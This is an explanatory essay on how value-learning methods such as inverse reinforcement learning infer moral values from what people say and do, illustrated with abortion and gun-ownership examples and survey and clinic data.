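# What People Say and What They Do as Evidence of Moral Values in Value Learning

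## What value learning infers from what people do and say

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to get machines to find out what people value, rather than having programmers specify it. Most of the evidence is behaviour, such as which roads people drive, which films they finish, and which of two chatbot answers they pick. On moral questions, people also say what they believe is right, and what they say does not always match what they do. Suppose Dana says that abortion is wrong and later has one, and her neighbour supports strict gun control but buys a handgun. A system meant to act on either woman's values must decide how to interpret the mismatch.

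A professed preference is what a person says she values or believes is right, whether in a survey, in public or in private. A revealed preference is what her choices suggest she values, assuming she chose what she wanted. If panic drove Dana's choice, that assumption fails and her revealed preference is a poor guide to her values. Her professed preference is also a poor guide if she told an interviewer what he hoped to hear.

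### From choices to values

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, collects numerical rewards and gradually learns which behaviour earns the most. This works well when somebody can write the reward down. In chess, for example, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Nobody has a comparable formula for cleaning a table, let alone for living decently. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* addressed this by starting from behaviour that the observer assumes is optimal and inferring the rewards that would explain it.

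Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is now the name for a family of such methods. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, a Google Maps project. Its engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

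A reward function is a numerical score over situations and actions that represents what a person values. A policy is the full rule for what she does in each situation, including what she says, since answering a pollster is also an action. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the term "planner" for the process, rational or flawed, that turns her reward function into her policy. They write this as p(R) = π, where R is the reward function, p is the planner and π is the policy. An observer sees only π, and usually only parts of it, so inferring R requires an assumption about p.

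Early IRL researchers assumed that the person acts optimally. Real people dither and press the wrong button, so much later work rests on Boltzmann rationality instead, the assumption that a person picks better options exponentially more often than worse ones, with random slips. In symbols, the probability that she takes action a in situation s is

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

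Here Q(s, a) is the total value she can expect from the action, including later consequences, and the rationality parameter β measures how reliably she picks the better option.

Suppose a commuter values a fast road at 2 points and a scenic road at 1. With β = 1, the chance that she takes the fast road is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73 per cent. The chance rises to 95 per cent with β = 3 and falls to 50 per cent with β = 0.

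IRL runs this calculation in reverse. Suppose an observer, still assuming β = 1, at first considers two reward functions equally likely: either the fast road is worth one point more to her, or the scenic road is. The observer works out how probable her choices are under each reward function by multiplying the probabilities of the separate choices, a procedure that Ho, Littman and colleagues describe in *Showing versus Doing* (2016). After one fast morning, the observer is 73 per cent confident that she prefers the fast road. After seven fast mornings and three scenic ones, the observer is 98 per cent confident, because the scenic mornings cancel only three of the fast ones.

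In this literature, noise is a random departure from a person's values that averages out over many observations, while an error is a systematic departure that does not. Suppose the commuter loves the scenic road but wrongly believes that it is closed. She takes the fast road on all ten mornings, and the observer ends up more than 99.99 per cent confident of a preference she does not have. More observations of the same kind would strengthen this false conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point that repeated suboptimal actions mislead an observer who assumes only random slips.

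The formula is also applied to what people say. Developers of chatbots rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people say which of two outputs they prefer and a program infers a reward function from their answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives the Boltzmann rule as the standard model for RLHF, usually with β fixed at one value for the overall noisiness of the feedback. A learner can therefore use the same equation for words and deeds, and the equation gives no reason to consider either more truthful.

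A person may also still be finding out what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film viewer who samples many genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best. Her early choices are poor evidence of her taste, even though she was not careless. Dana may likewise have learned something about her own values between her statement and her later act, or she may have changed her mind.

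### The same inference in economics

Economists inferred preferences from choices long before inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Revealed preference theory is based on the idea that people's choices carry information about their preferences, and Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it similar in spirit to IRL. Rawat and Rust show that standard econometric models of repeated choice and a leading form of IRL arrive at the same Boltzmann formula.

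The two fields explain the apparent randomness differently. In the econometric reading, the person makes no mistakes. Her choices look random only because she knows things that the analyst's data leave out, such as a sick child or a late shift. Bayesian IRL, an early probabilistic version of IRL, treats the same randomness as a failure to optimise. The difference matters a lot in Dana's case, because the same formula can describe her whether she made a mistake or had reasons that nobody recorded.

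The aims also differ. Econometricians mostly want to know how people would respond to a change, such as a lower tax on new cars in Denmark, and whether they would be better off. IRL researchers mostly want a machine that behaves well. Someone who only forecasts doesn't need to separate people's values from their mistakes if the forecasts are accurate, but a machine that acted for Dana without separating them would pursue her mistakes along with her values.

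Classical IRL assumes that a person maximises some reward and then estimates which one. Some revealed preference methods first test whether any reward function could account for the observed choices. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes such a test, which checks whether a set of inequalities has a solution. A person who chooses tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday, in otherwise identical circumstances, would fail the simplest test of this kind. Dana would pass it even though her act conflicts with her words, because the test uses only acts.

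Some economists go further and hold that preferences are only redescriptions of behaviour. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call this view behaviourism and argue instead that preferences are real mental states. For a strict behaviourist, Dana cannot act against her preferences, because whatever she did was what she preferred. Her act can be a mistake only if behaviour can misrepresent preferences. Behavioural economists commonly treat departures from standard rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen had she reasoned correctly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) describes and criticises this practice.

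### Wrong, illegal, and what I would do

A learner should check that there is a gap between what a person says and does before trying to explain it. People often confuse the questions of whether abortion is wrong, whether it should be illegal, and whether they would have one or help someone else to have one. A person can give different answers to these questions without contradicting herself.

Pew Research Center's *America's Abortion Quandary* (2022) shows how often people give different answers about whether abortion is wrong and whether it should be illegal. Pew surveyed 10,441 US adults in March 2022, and 48 per cent said that there are situations in which abortion is morally wrong but should still be legal. Another 22 per cent said that it should be illegal whenever it is wrong. The 28 per cent who regarded abortion as always acceptable or as no moral issue were not asked the question.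 The more permissive answer was more common in both parties and among white evangelical Protestants. One woman explained that she opposed abortion in most cases but remembered the years before it was legal, when many women died. If she votes to keep it legal, a learner that scores her vote against her moral view will wrongly record the two as inconsistent.

The answers are still related. Among adults who would ban abortion in all cases, 86 per cent also say it is always wrong. A learner can therefore use one answer as evidence about the other without treating the two as the same.

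People's moral statements can also leave out exceptions. In the same survey, 13 per cent of adults called abortion wrong in all cases, while a third called it wrong in most. If Dana belongs to the larger group, "abortion is wrong" is shorthand for a rule with exceptions, and her own pregnancy may have been one of them. If so, her choice was consistent with her values, and the learner had recorded her rule too coarsely.

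In *Discordant benevolence*, Cowan, Bruce and colleagues (2022) used the 2018 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US residents, to study whether people would help a close friend or relative who had decided to have an abortion. Among those morally opposed to abortion, a majority said they would give emotional support, almost half would help with arrangements such as a ride or childcare, and over a third would help with associated costs. Respondents were describing hypothetical help, so their answers do not show what anyone did. A learner also should not infer that someone who would help a friend or relative in this situation would have an abortion herself, because these are different acts.

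Gun questions divide in the same way, into whether it is wrong to keep a handgun, whether the law should restrict handguns, and whether I would own one. If the neighbour's "strict gun control" means licences and training, and she obtained both, her purchase fits her principles. If she means that no private citizen should have a handgun, her purchase appears to conflict with them, though she might still hold that everyone should disarm together and that she need not go first. Dana's words are about right and wrong, while her neighbour's are about the law, so the gap between the neighbour's words and her purchase is easier to explain away. To make the two cases comparable, I assume from here on that Dana meant her rule to cover her own circumstances and that the neighbour thinks private citizens like herself should not keep handguns.

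### When the gap is real

Common explanations for a gap between what people say and do that remains after this check include weak will, hypocrisy and social desirability bias. Weak will is acting against one's own judgement of what is best, as when someone who has decided to stop smoking lights a cigarette. Hypocrisy is professing a standard in order to appear moral while avoiding the cost of keeping it. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that the audience will approve of. Unlike a hypocrite, a person showing this bias need not be evading anything and may only want to get through an awkward interview.

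What people disclose about their own acts also depends on the audience. *Secrets and Misperceptions* reports that Americans who strongly oppose abortion are less likely to hear of somebody else's abortion than pro-choice Americans with the same demographic background. Selective telling could explain this, but so could differences in whom the two groups know. Either way, a learner that relies on what people hear from one another would get a skewed count of the acts.

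A value is outweighed when a person holds it but other values or pressures override it in a particular choice. In *Moral Dilemmas*, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe familiar situations in which a person's loyalties conflict or she cannot meet all her obligations. Whatever she does, she acts against at least one of her values. Cowan and colleagues draw on a theory in which people rank their values, and the relative importance of the values at stake guides what they do. In this theory, a person can act against a value she sincerely holds because she ranks another one higher.

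Readers can explain the same evidence differently. In The Conversation, one of Cowan's co-authors considers whether opponents of abortion who help a friend are hypocrites and answers that requests for help involve competing values. *Even Pro-Lifers Help Loved Ones Who Need an Abortion*, a column in The Nation, takes the same study as a sign that some people who call abortion murder may not really believe it. The survey figures do not show which explanation is right, because both predict that some opponents will offer help.

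### What a learner would conclude about Dana and her neighbour

A learner has to decide whether to treat each act or statement as noise, error, or signal. Treating it as signal means taking it at face value as showing what the person values.

| Treatment | The act | The statement |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A random slip, which other choices would correct | A careless or misheard answer, which asking again would correct |
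| Error | A systematic failure to follow her values, such as weak will | A systematic misreport of her values, such as hypocrisy or social desirability bias |
| Signal | She did what she valued most in the circumstances | She values what she says she values |

If the learner treats the act as noise, it keeps Dana's stated view almost unchanged and relies on more choices to average out the slip. Most people never make those further choices, since a woman may face this decision once in her life or not at all. An abortion is also hard to explain as a slip. Cowan and colleagues report that, at the time of their study, an abortion in the United States cost about $500 on average in the first trimester, often required a long drive and time off work, and in many states involved a waiting period of 18 to 72 hours. Buying a handgun takes some deliberation too. The statement is easier to explain as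 noise, because a person can tick the wrong box in a second, but that explanation weakens if Dana gives the same answer five times.

If a value learner treats what people say as evidence of their values and what they do as a mistake, it will infer that they acted from weak will. On this reading, Dana values not having an abortion, but fear or pressure from a partner stopped her from acting on that value. Her neighbour would rather live without a handgun, but bought one in a fright after a burglary down the street. An assistant built on this reading would try to help each of them keep to her principle next time, and might suggest that the neighbour sell the gun. If the reading is wrong, the assistant's attempt to help would work against a considered decision.

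The reverse approach treats what people do as evidence of their values and what they say as error. On this reading, Dana does not much mind abortion but says she does because her congregation expects it, and her neighbour says what her colleagues want to hear about guns. The assistant would therefore discount what each woman says on the subject. If this reading is wrong, the assistant has dismissed a sincere conviction because of what someone did in one hard week.

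The act and the statement can both be signals, which is the outweighed-value reading. In this reading, Dana believes abortion is wrong, but her health or the children she already has mattered more that month. Her neighbour believes private handguns do harm, but she wanted protection. The learner's reward function needs at least two terms for each woman, one for the principle and one for whatever outweighed it, and a single act shows only which was larger on that occasion.

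These readings lead to different predictions. If the value was outweighed, the person should choose differently when circumstances change. Dana might continue a later pregnancy if she had more money, and her neighbour might sell the gun if she moved to a safer street. If the person was weak-willed, she should choose differently when she has time and is calm. If she said something for an audience, she should say something different to a different audience. None of these predictions depends on which party the person votes for, so a designer who attributes Dana's act to weakness and her neighbour's to her true values, or the reverse, needs to give a reason other than politics.

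One abortion and one survey answer are not enough to show which of these readings is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even a person's complete policy is compatible with any reward function unless the observer makes assumptions about how that person plans.

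## Mathematical results on what behaviour alone can show

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows Dana's complete policy, including what she would do and say in situations that never arose, so watching her more would not help.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. If every score in Dana's reward function doubled, she would make the same choices, but this ambiguity is harmless because she would also rank everything in the same order. A person may also never encounter the situations that would reveal some of her preferences. An observer can solve this problem by watching her in enough different environments, provided that she acts optimally in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity arises when the observer does not know how rational she is, and watching her in more environments may never remove it.

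### Any values fit any conduct

Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. With this planner, every reward function fits the behaviour.

Suppose Dana's policy covers only two situations. When an interviewer asks her about abortion, she says it is wrong. When she is pregnant and short of money, she has an abortion. Each row of the table below pairs a reward function with a planner, and all four pairs produce exactly this behaviour.

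| Reading of Dana | Score for saying "wrong" / "acceptable" | Score for abortion / continuing | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with permissive values | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Picks the higher score |
| Weak-willed, with opposing values | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Picks the higher score, except under acute pressure, when it picks the lower |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Produces this conduct whatever the scores are |
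| Reversed | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Picks the lower score |

On the rational reading, Dana gets a point for saying "wrong" because her congregation approves. On the reversed reading, she would like to call abortion acceptable and to continue the pregnancy, but she does neither because she always does what she values least. Few people would take the indifferent or the reversed reading seriously, but her conduct rules out neither. The choice between the other two readings determines whether an assistant would help Dana get another abortion or avoid one.

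The outweighed-value reading has no row of its own because its total is the same as the rational one. If breaking her principle subtracts two points and protecting the children Dana already has adds three, the abortion still scores 1, and a single choice shows only the total. An observer who knew that Dana was rational could separate the two readings by seeing what she does when she has more money. Without that knowledge, the observer could not interpret her decision to continue a later pregnancy in better times, because the reason might be that her principle no longer conflicted with protecting her children, or that her will fails when money is short.

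The assistant also cannot guarantee low regret, which is the difference between the best achievable outcome and the one it brings about. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible. Dana's conduct excludes no reward function, so the assistant cannot rule that one out.

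### Adding what she says

Dana's statements about her values are part of her policy, and the table already includes one, so her own account does not settle the matter. If she says the same thing to a pollster, to a friend and in her diary, each statement adds a situation to the policy, and the theorem still holds for the larger policy. The rational reading would need an extra score for keeping up appearances to herself, which seems contrived but fits the policy.

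An assumption about how a person's words relate to her values would help, for example that people speak sincerely when they have nothing to gain by lying. Some models use lies as clues to what a person values, and they also need such an assumption. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, consider stated and revealed preferences equally inadequate on their own.

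### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. A learner could do likewise and choose the simplest pair of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. They then construct three absurd explanations that fit any policy π:

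$$(p_\pi,\ 0), \qquad (p_g,\ R_\pi), \qquad (-p_g,\ -R_\pi)$$

In the indifferent pair, (p_π, 0), the person values nothing and her planner produces π regardless of the reward. In the greedy pair, R_π gives one point for doing what π does and nothing for anything else, and the planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reversed pair negates both this planner and this reward, so the person hates everything she does and always picks the worst option.

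These are the indifferent, rational and reversed rows of Dana's table. The rational row belongs with the other two because, with only two situations to explain, its scores just restate what she did. A serious account of a rational Dana would derive the scores from a few things she cares about and apply those same things to the rest of her life.

The absurd pairs are simple, in that each is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. For any explanation (p, R), however sensible, running p on R produces π, so a program for the explanation becomes a program for π with one short extra command. A few more lines then produce any of the absurd pairs from π. For the indifferent pair, these lines amount to "ignore the reward function and do π".

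A similar argument shows that a learner cannot use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its negative. Define −p as the planner that flips the sign of the reward function it receives and then does what p would do. Given −R, it flips the sign back and produces p(R), which is π. Adding the two minus signs makes the program only slightly longer. A learner looking for the simplest account of Dana could therefore find two of nearly the same length, one in which she opposes abortion and another in which she favours it.

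The proofs of these results assume that the programming language can express the conversions briefly, as ordinary languages can. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account of Dana is the single symbol 0, and that account would then be the shortest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is *more* complex than the absurd ones, but they argue for this only informally. They could hardly prove it, because by "sensible" they mean "in line with human judgement", which nobody has defined mathematically. They argue that a sensible account has to record how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to include that difference. Armstrong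 and Mindermann add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and individuals, and that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of rationality for thousands of years without success. The long search is weak evidence, since some simple theories also took a long time to find.

If the conjecture is true, a learner that ranks simpler explanations higher will rank an absurd account of Dana above the sensible one. Even if it is false, much of the argument still holds, because the absurd explanations would be close to the shortest possible and the sensible one could at best be about as short.

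Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting running time as well would not rule out the indifferent pair, and that letting the planner inspect the reward function's code would not rule out the other two. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function does not rule out the indifferent pair either, because its reward function is zero. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but a learner could then treat Dana as indifferent in half of her situations and greedy in the rest.

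### How people manage it

People judge one another's values and weaknesses every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is consistent with the theorem, which applies to people too, because people who agree must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which values a person is likely to have.

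I find this reply convincing for everyday cases. If a man trips on a kerb, nearly everyone would say that he did not want to fall. I find it less convincing in Dana's case, because people seem to lack shared assumptions there, as they did when the column in The Nation and Cowan's co-author interpreted the same survey differently.

Another reply is that the observer should look inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may be in love with Bob, believe from his manner that he has the better hand, and call so that he wins. In this hand the two reward functions are negatives of each other. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code and see whether she consulted the cards or Bob's manner,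 provided the names in the code meant what they appeared to mean. Nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain in this way. Even if a scan showed that Dana felt fear when she made her decision, it would not show whether the fear distorted her judgement or alerted her to a real danger.

### Learning a person's biases from data

A more practical reply is to learn the planner instead of guessing it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using simulated people who moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, misjudged risks or were drawn to nearby temptations, and half of them also made random slips. A neural network had to learn from 8,000 demonstrations how each simulated person planned and what she wanted.

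The researchers accepted the impossibility result and added assumptions to get around it. They assumed that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and either that the learner is given what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. To build in near-optimality, they trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then let it adjust.

They scored each method by the share of the available reward an agent earned for the person by acting on the inferred reward function. Averaged over all the simulated people, a network that assumed perfect planning earned 67 per cent and one that assumed Boltzmann rationality earned 80 per cent. A network that learned the planner earned about 90 per cent when some rewards were known and 86 per cent with the near-optimal start. Without that start, the figure fell to 3 per cent.

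Yet when the researchers moved the walls, the network without the near-optimal start predicted 72 per cent of the perfect planner's actions, against 64 per cent for the network that had it. The network without the start had learned to predict the person's actions while learning almost nothing useful about what she wanted, as one would expect from the theorem.

Learning the planner also had a drawback, because neural networks plan only approximately. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning model earned 98 per cent of the reward, while the learned planners earned about 87 per cent. The same exact model earned less than 9 per cent when the person made random slips, so exact planning helped only when the model roughly suited the person. Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise that combines data with what psychologists already know about biases.

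To use this method on Dana, a learner might study how she plans her shopping and her commute, where her aims are fairly obvious, and then apply the same planner to her decision about her pregnancy. Shah and colleagues call the assumption that people plan alike across tasks very strong, and it seems even stronger when the tasks are as different as commuting and deciding whether to have an abortion. Starting with a near-optimal planner also inclines the learner to treat her abortion as what she wanted before it has any evidence that it was.

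### If the observer already knows the planner

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine the easier problem of how much an observer can learn once it has settled on a planner. If the person really is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows her complete policy, it can find a reward function that ranks every possible policy in the same order as her true reward function does. If she is perfectly rational, the observer can usually learn only which policies are best. Random slips are informative because their frequency depends on how much she prefers one option to another, as with the commuter who takes the fast road 73 per cent of the time.

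The positive result holds only while the environment stays the same. Suppose Dana's neighbour gets half a point of reward for not owning a handgun, and if she buys one, there is an even chance that people will find out. She might get two points if they find out and none if they don't, because she wants burglars to hear of it. Or she might get two points only if nobody finds out. Buying is worth one point on average in both cases, so she buys the gun and the observer cannot tell which reward function she has. If the state then publishes a register of gun owners, buying becomes worth two points under the first reward function and nothing under the second, so it is the better choice only under the first.

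Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. If the way actions lead to outcomes changes at all, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour are the maximum distance of 1 apart in the new environment. The same is true if the weight on future rewards changes, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. These are worst cases, and a learner may do much better by luck. But laws on abortion and guns do change, and a reward function learned under the old law is not guaranteed to be accurate under the new one.

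They also consider an observer who is wrong about the planner. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can have the wrong value of β, the rationality parameter, and still recover the person's full ranking of policies, but any other mistake about the planner can produce a wrong ranking. If the observer only wants to know what would be best for the person, it is enough that the person takes the best action in each situation more often than any other. Someone who gives in to temptation one time in five meets this condition, but if her will is so weak that she usually gives in, the observer will conclude that she wanted to.

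### When mistakes are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an observer can learn more about people's values from irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour, if the observer knows what kind of irrationality is involved. The researchers simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including random slips, optimism, short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting, in 20 randomly generated environments. For seven of the eight, at some strength and with enough data, the observer learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person.

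Their driving example shows how this can happen. A simulated driver has to merge into traffic, and the observer wants to know how much she cares about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they cared about, so the observer learned almost nothing. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake and the rest merged, which removed about half of the observer's uncertainty.

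The same reasoning applies to Dana. Suppose she cares only about her principle, and a bad month makes ending a pregnancy feel three points better than it is. If she has an abortion in a bad month, her principle is worth less than three points to her, and if she continues the pregnancy, it is worth more. A perfectly firm Dana would continue the pregnancy whether or not the month was bad, so the observer would learn less about the strength of her conviction.

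To infer people's values from biased behaviour, the observer has to know about their biases. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume Boltzmann rationality for people with other biases, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often gave better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. This makes the task more manageable, but somebody still has to identify the kind of bias. The researchers used simulations partly because nobody can independently observe a real person's reward function to check the answer.

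### When the person is still learning

The results so far assume that the person's planner and values stay fixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study someone who chooses badly at first and improves with experience. Their weaker assumption is that her average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which option is best for her simply by guessing that it is the one she chose last time.

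They prove that the observer cannot count on learning anything more under this assumption. A woman who continues every pregnancy may be strongly opposed to abortion, or she may be indifferent between the options and have settled into one of them. Her choices are the same either way, so no method can determine from them how strongly she feels.

If the observer instead assumes that she chooses using an estimate of her own values, with Boltzmann-style slips, and that this estimate becomes more accurate over time, it can also recover the strength of her preferences. When her estimate improves fast enough, a hundred times as many choices cuts the observer's average error to roughly a tenth. This guarantee applies only after she has tried every option at least once, and it is loose if she hardly ever chooses one of them. Researchers don't yet know whether similar guarantees hold for some other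 measures of error. A film service can collect this many choices, but no one will ever have that many from Dana.

Both versions also assume that a person's later choices are closer to her values than her earlier ones. If Dana opposed abortion at 20 and had one at 30, the assumption favours the act over the principle, and it does the reverse for a woman who had an abortion at 20 and came to oppose it by 30. The assumption has no political slant, but it is normative, since some people drift away from what they value.

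### What an assumption would have to say about Dana

Gorman and Armstrong give examples of normative assumptions that a designer might add. One, from everyday psychology, is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. Others are that moral values matter more than tastes, and that a learner should correct for unconscious prejudices and fears. They think writing out a full list by hand would be prohibitively complex.

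Neither of the last two would settle Dana's case as it stands. Ranking moral values above tastes would help if she had ended the pregnancy to take a holiday, but she did it out of concern for the children she already has, which is also a moral value. Correcting for fear supports her principle if she went to the clinic because she was afraid, but it supports her act if she said that abortion is wrong out of fear of her congregation.

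A usable assumption must specify which circumstances make a choice unreliable as evidence of values, which circumstances count as reasons for the choice, and when to treat a statement as sincere. For example, a designer might treat an act as an error if the person did it in acute fear or under pressure from someone else and disowns it once she is calm, and as evidence of her values otherwise. The designer might also treat a statement as sincere if she repeats it where nobody she knows could find out. If Dana disowns the abortion and repeats her view in private, this rule implies that she was weak-willed. If she stands by the abortion but still says in private that abortion is wrong, it implies that other considerations outweighed her principle. If she stands by it and says in private that abortion is acceptable, it implies that her values are permissive.

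An observer can find out whether Dana disowns the abortion, but it cannot learn from her behaviour whether her calm judgement should overrule her frightened one. One designer might assume that it should, while another might hold that people discover what matters to them in a crisis. Neither has to decide whether abortion is wrong, but each must apply the same rule to the neighbour, who bought her handgun in a fright after a burglary. If the neighbour still stands by the purchase a year later and a designer counts it as a mistake, that designer must also count Dana's abortion as a mistake when Dana stands by it, or point to a difference between the two decisions other than their subject.

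## Surveys and clinic studies of abortion, and gun owners' views

Dana and her neighbour are invented, so a designer also needs to know how many real people are in their position. For abortion, researchers can ask patients what they believe and compare each woman's answer with her decision to have an abortion. For guns, pollsters can ask owners what they think of gun ownership and gun laws.

### What patients believe

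The Turnaway Study followed women who went to 30 American clinics for an abortion between 2008 and 2010. Advancing New Standards in Reproductive Health (ANSIRH), a research group at the University of California, San Francisco, that favours access to abortion, ran the study. Each clinic had a limit on how late in pregnancy it would perform an abortion. The researchers recruited women who came up to two weeks before the limit and had the abortion, and women who came up to three weeks after it and left without one. They also recruited women who had an abortion in the first trimester, as 92 per cent of American patients did at the time. Interviewers telephoned all of them eight days later and then every six months for five years.

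*Attitudes Toward Abortion After Receiving vs. Being Denied an Abortion* (Woodruff, Biggs and colleagues, 2018) analysed the answers of 812 of these women. Six months after going to the clinic, 20 per cent said abortion is morally wrong, 15 per cent said it depends on the circumstances, and 65 per cent said it is not wrong. 80 per cent supported a legal right to abortion in all situations, 18 per cent supported it only in special situations such as rape or incest, and 3 per cent opposed it in every situation.

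The women who called abortion wrong could have answered "it depends", so they were probably not all using "wrong" as shorthand for a rule with exceptions. But the interviewers asked about abortion in general, and a woman who called it wrong may still excuse her own.

Very few of these women wanted to ban the procedure they had sought. Of the 154 who called abortion wrong, 70 wanted it legal in all situations and another 61 wanted it legal in special ones. At most 23 women, about 3 per cent of the sample, thought abortion was wrong and should never be legal. Pew Research Center's survey of US adults showed that patients are not unusual in separating whether abortion is wrong from whether it should be legal.

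Woodruff and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Thomas, Norris and Gallo, which found that about 4 per cent of US abortion patients think abortion should be illegal in all or most cases. This seems hard to reconcile with the Turnaway study, in which about a fifth of the women would allow abortion only in cases such as rape or incest, or never. The wording may explain the difference. The Turnaway interviewers offered no option between a general right and a right "only in special situations like rape or incest", so neither answer fitted a woman who would allow most abortions but not late ones. Woodruff and colleagues concede that their wording may have exaggerated extreme positions. The patients also differed, since 89 per cent of the first-trimester group supported a general right.

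### How the outcome changes the answers

Women who gave birth after the clinics turned them away were less favourable to abortion than women who obtained one just before the limit. Six months after the clinic visit, 30 per cent of those turned away called abortion wrong, compared with 18 per cent of those who had obtained one. A legal right to abortion had the support of 62 per cent of the first group and 78 per cent of the second. After four and a half years, support had risen to 77 and 88 per cent respectively, but a difference remained.

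The women noticed some of this change themselves. At six months, 33 per cent of those who had an abortion just before the limit said they had become more supportive of abortion rights, and 6 per cent said less supportive. Of those who were past the limit and gave birth, 9 per cent said they had become more supportive and 21 per cent less.

Woodruff and colleagues suggest that people come to favour whichever option they end up with, even when someone else has imposed it, as happened here. A woman who now loves her child may find it hard to keep thinking she should have been able to end the pregnancy. The two groups were alike in education, marital status and religious affiliation, but the women who gave birth were younger and less likely to have a job. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not check what the women had believed before they became pregnant.

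This is a problem for a learner that uses statements to interpret choices. Both groups of women sought an abortion, and a difference of a few weeks in how far along they were determined whether they got one. If the learner treats their answers six months later as the values behind that choice, it will conclude that the women who gave birth had been more opposed to abortion all along. A learner with only medical records will do worse, because it will count 146 births as decisions to continue a pregnancy when all 146 women had tried to end theirs.

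At least five years after the clinic visit, an interviewer spoke at length to 31 of the women, and 19 talked about their views on abortion. Eleven of the 19 made both favourable and unfavourable remarks. Nearly half said the experience had changed their minds, often by making them more sympathetic to other women. One woman, whom a clinic had turned away at 21, said she hated "to be a hypocrite" by opposing something she had seriously considered. She then said she would be against it if somebody asked her, and that she understood what women in that situation were going through.

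Some patients also hold other women to a different standard than themselves. Woodruff and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Cockrill and Weitz in which patients supported rules to ensure that "other women" made informed decisions, but considered their own decisions already well informed. If Dana thinks this way, her statement that abortion is wrong may mostly reflect how she imagines other people's abortions.

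### Whether women stand by the decision

How a learner should interpret Dana's abortion depends partly on whether she disowns it once she is calm. In *Decision Rightness and Emotional Responses to Abortion in the United States*, Rocca, Kimport and colleagues (2015) used the Turnaway data to find out how often patients disown their abortions. At every interview over three years, 95 per cent said the abortion had been the right decision for them.

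Reardon, Rafferty and Longbons (2023), in *The Effects of Abortion Decision Rightness and Decision Type on Women's Satisfaction*, dispute what this figure means. Reardon works at the Elliot Institute and Longbons at the Charlotte Lozier Institute, both of which oppose abortion. The researchers paid an online survey company to recruit 1,000 American women aged 41 to 45 without revealing the topic, and 226 of those who reported an abortion completed the survey. These women chose one of four descriptions of their decision, then used a slider to show how far they agreed that the decision had been right for them, given their situation.

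| How the woman described her abortion | Share of the 226 women | Share of that group leaning towards "right decision" |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted and consistent with her values and preferences | 33% | 95% |
| Accepted but inconsistent with her values or preferences | 43% | 90% |
| Unwanted and contrary to her values and preferences | 14% | 63% |
| Coerced and contrary to her values and preferences | 10% | 41% |

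Reardon and colleagues conclude that two-thirds of the women experienced their abortions as a violation of their own values and preferences, but the answers don't quite support this. The largest group had chosen the words "values *or* preferences", which also fit a woman who has no moral objection to abortion but would have liked a baby and couldn't afford one. On separate scales from 0 to 100, this group's average ratings for conflict with their moral beliefs and with their maternal desires were both close to the midpoint. Some of these women clearly felt a moral conflict, but the category doesn't show how many.

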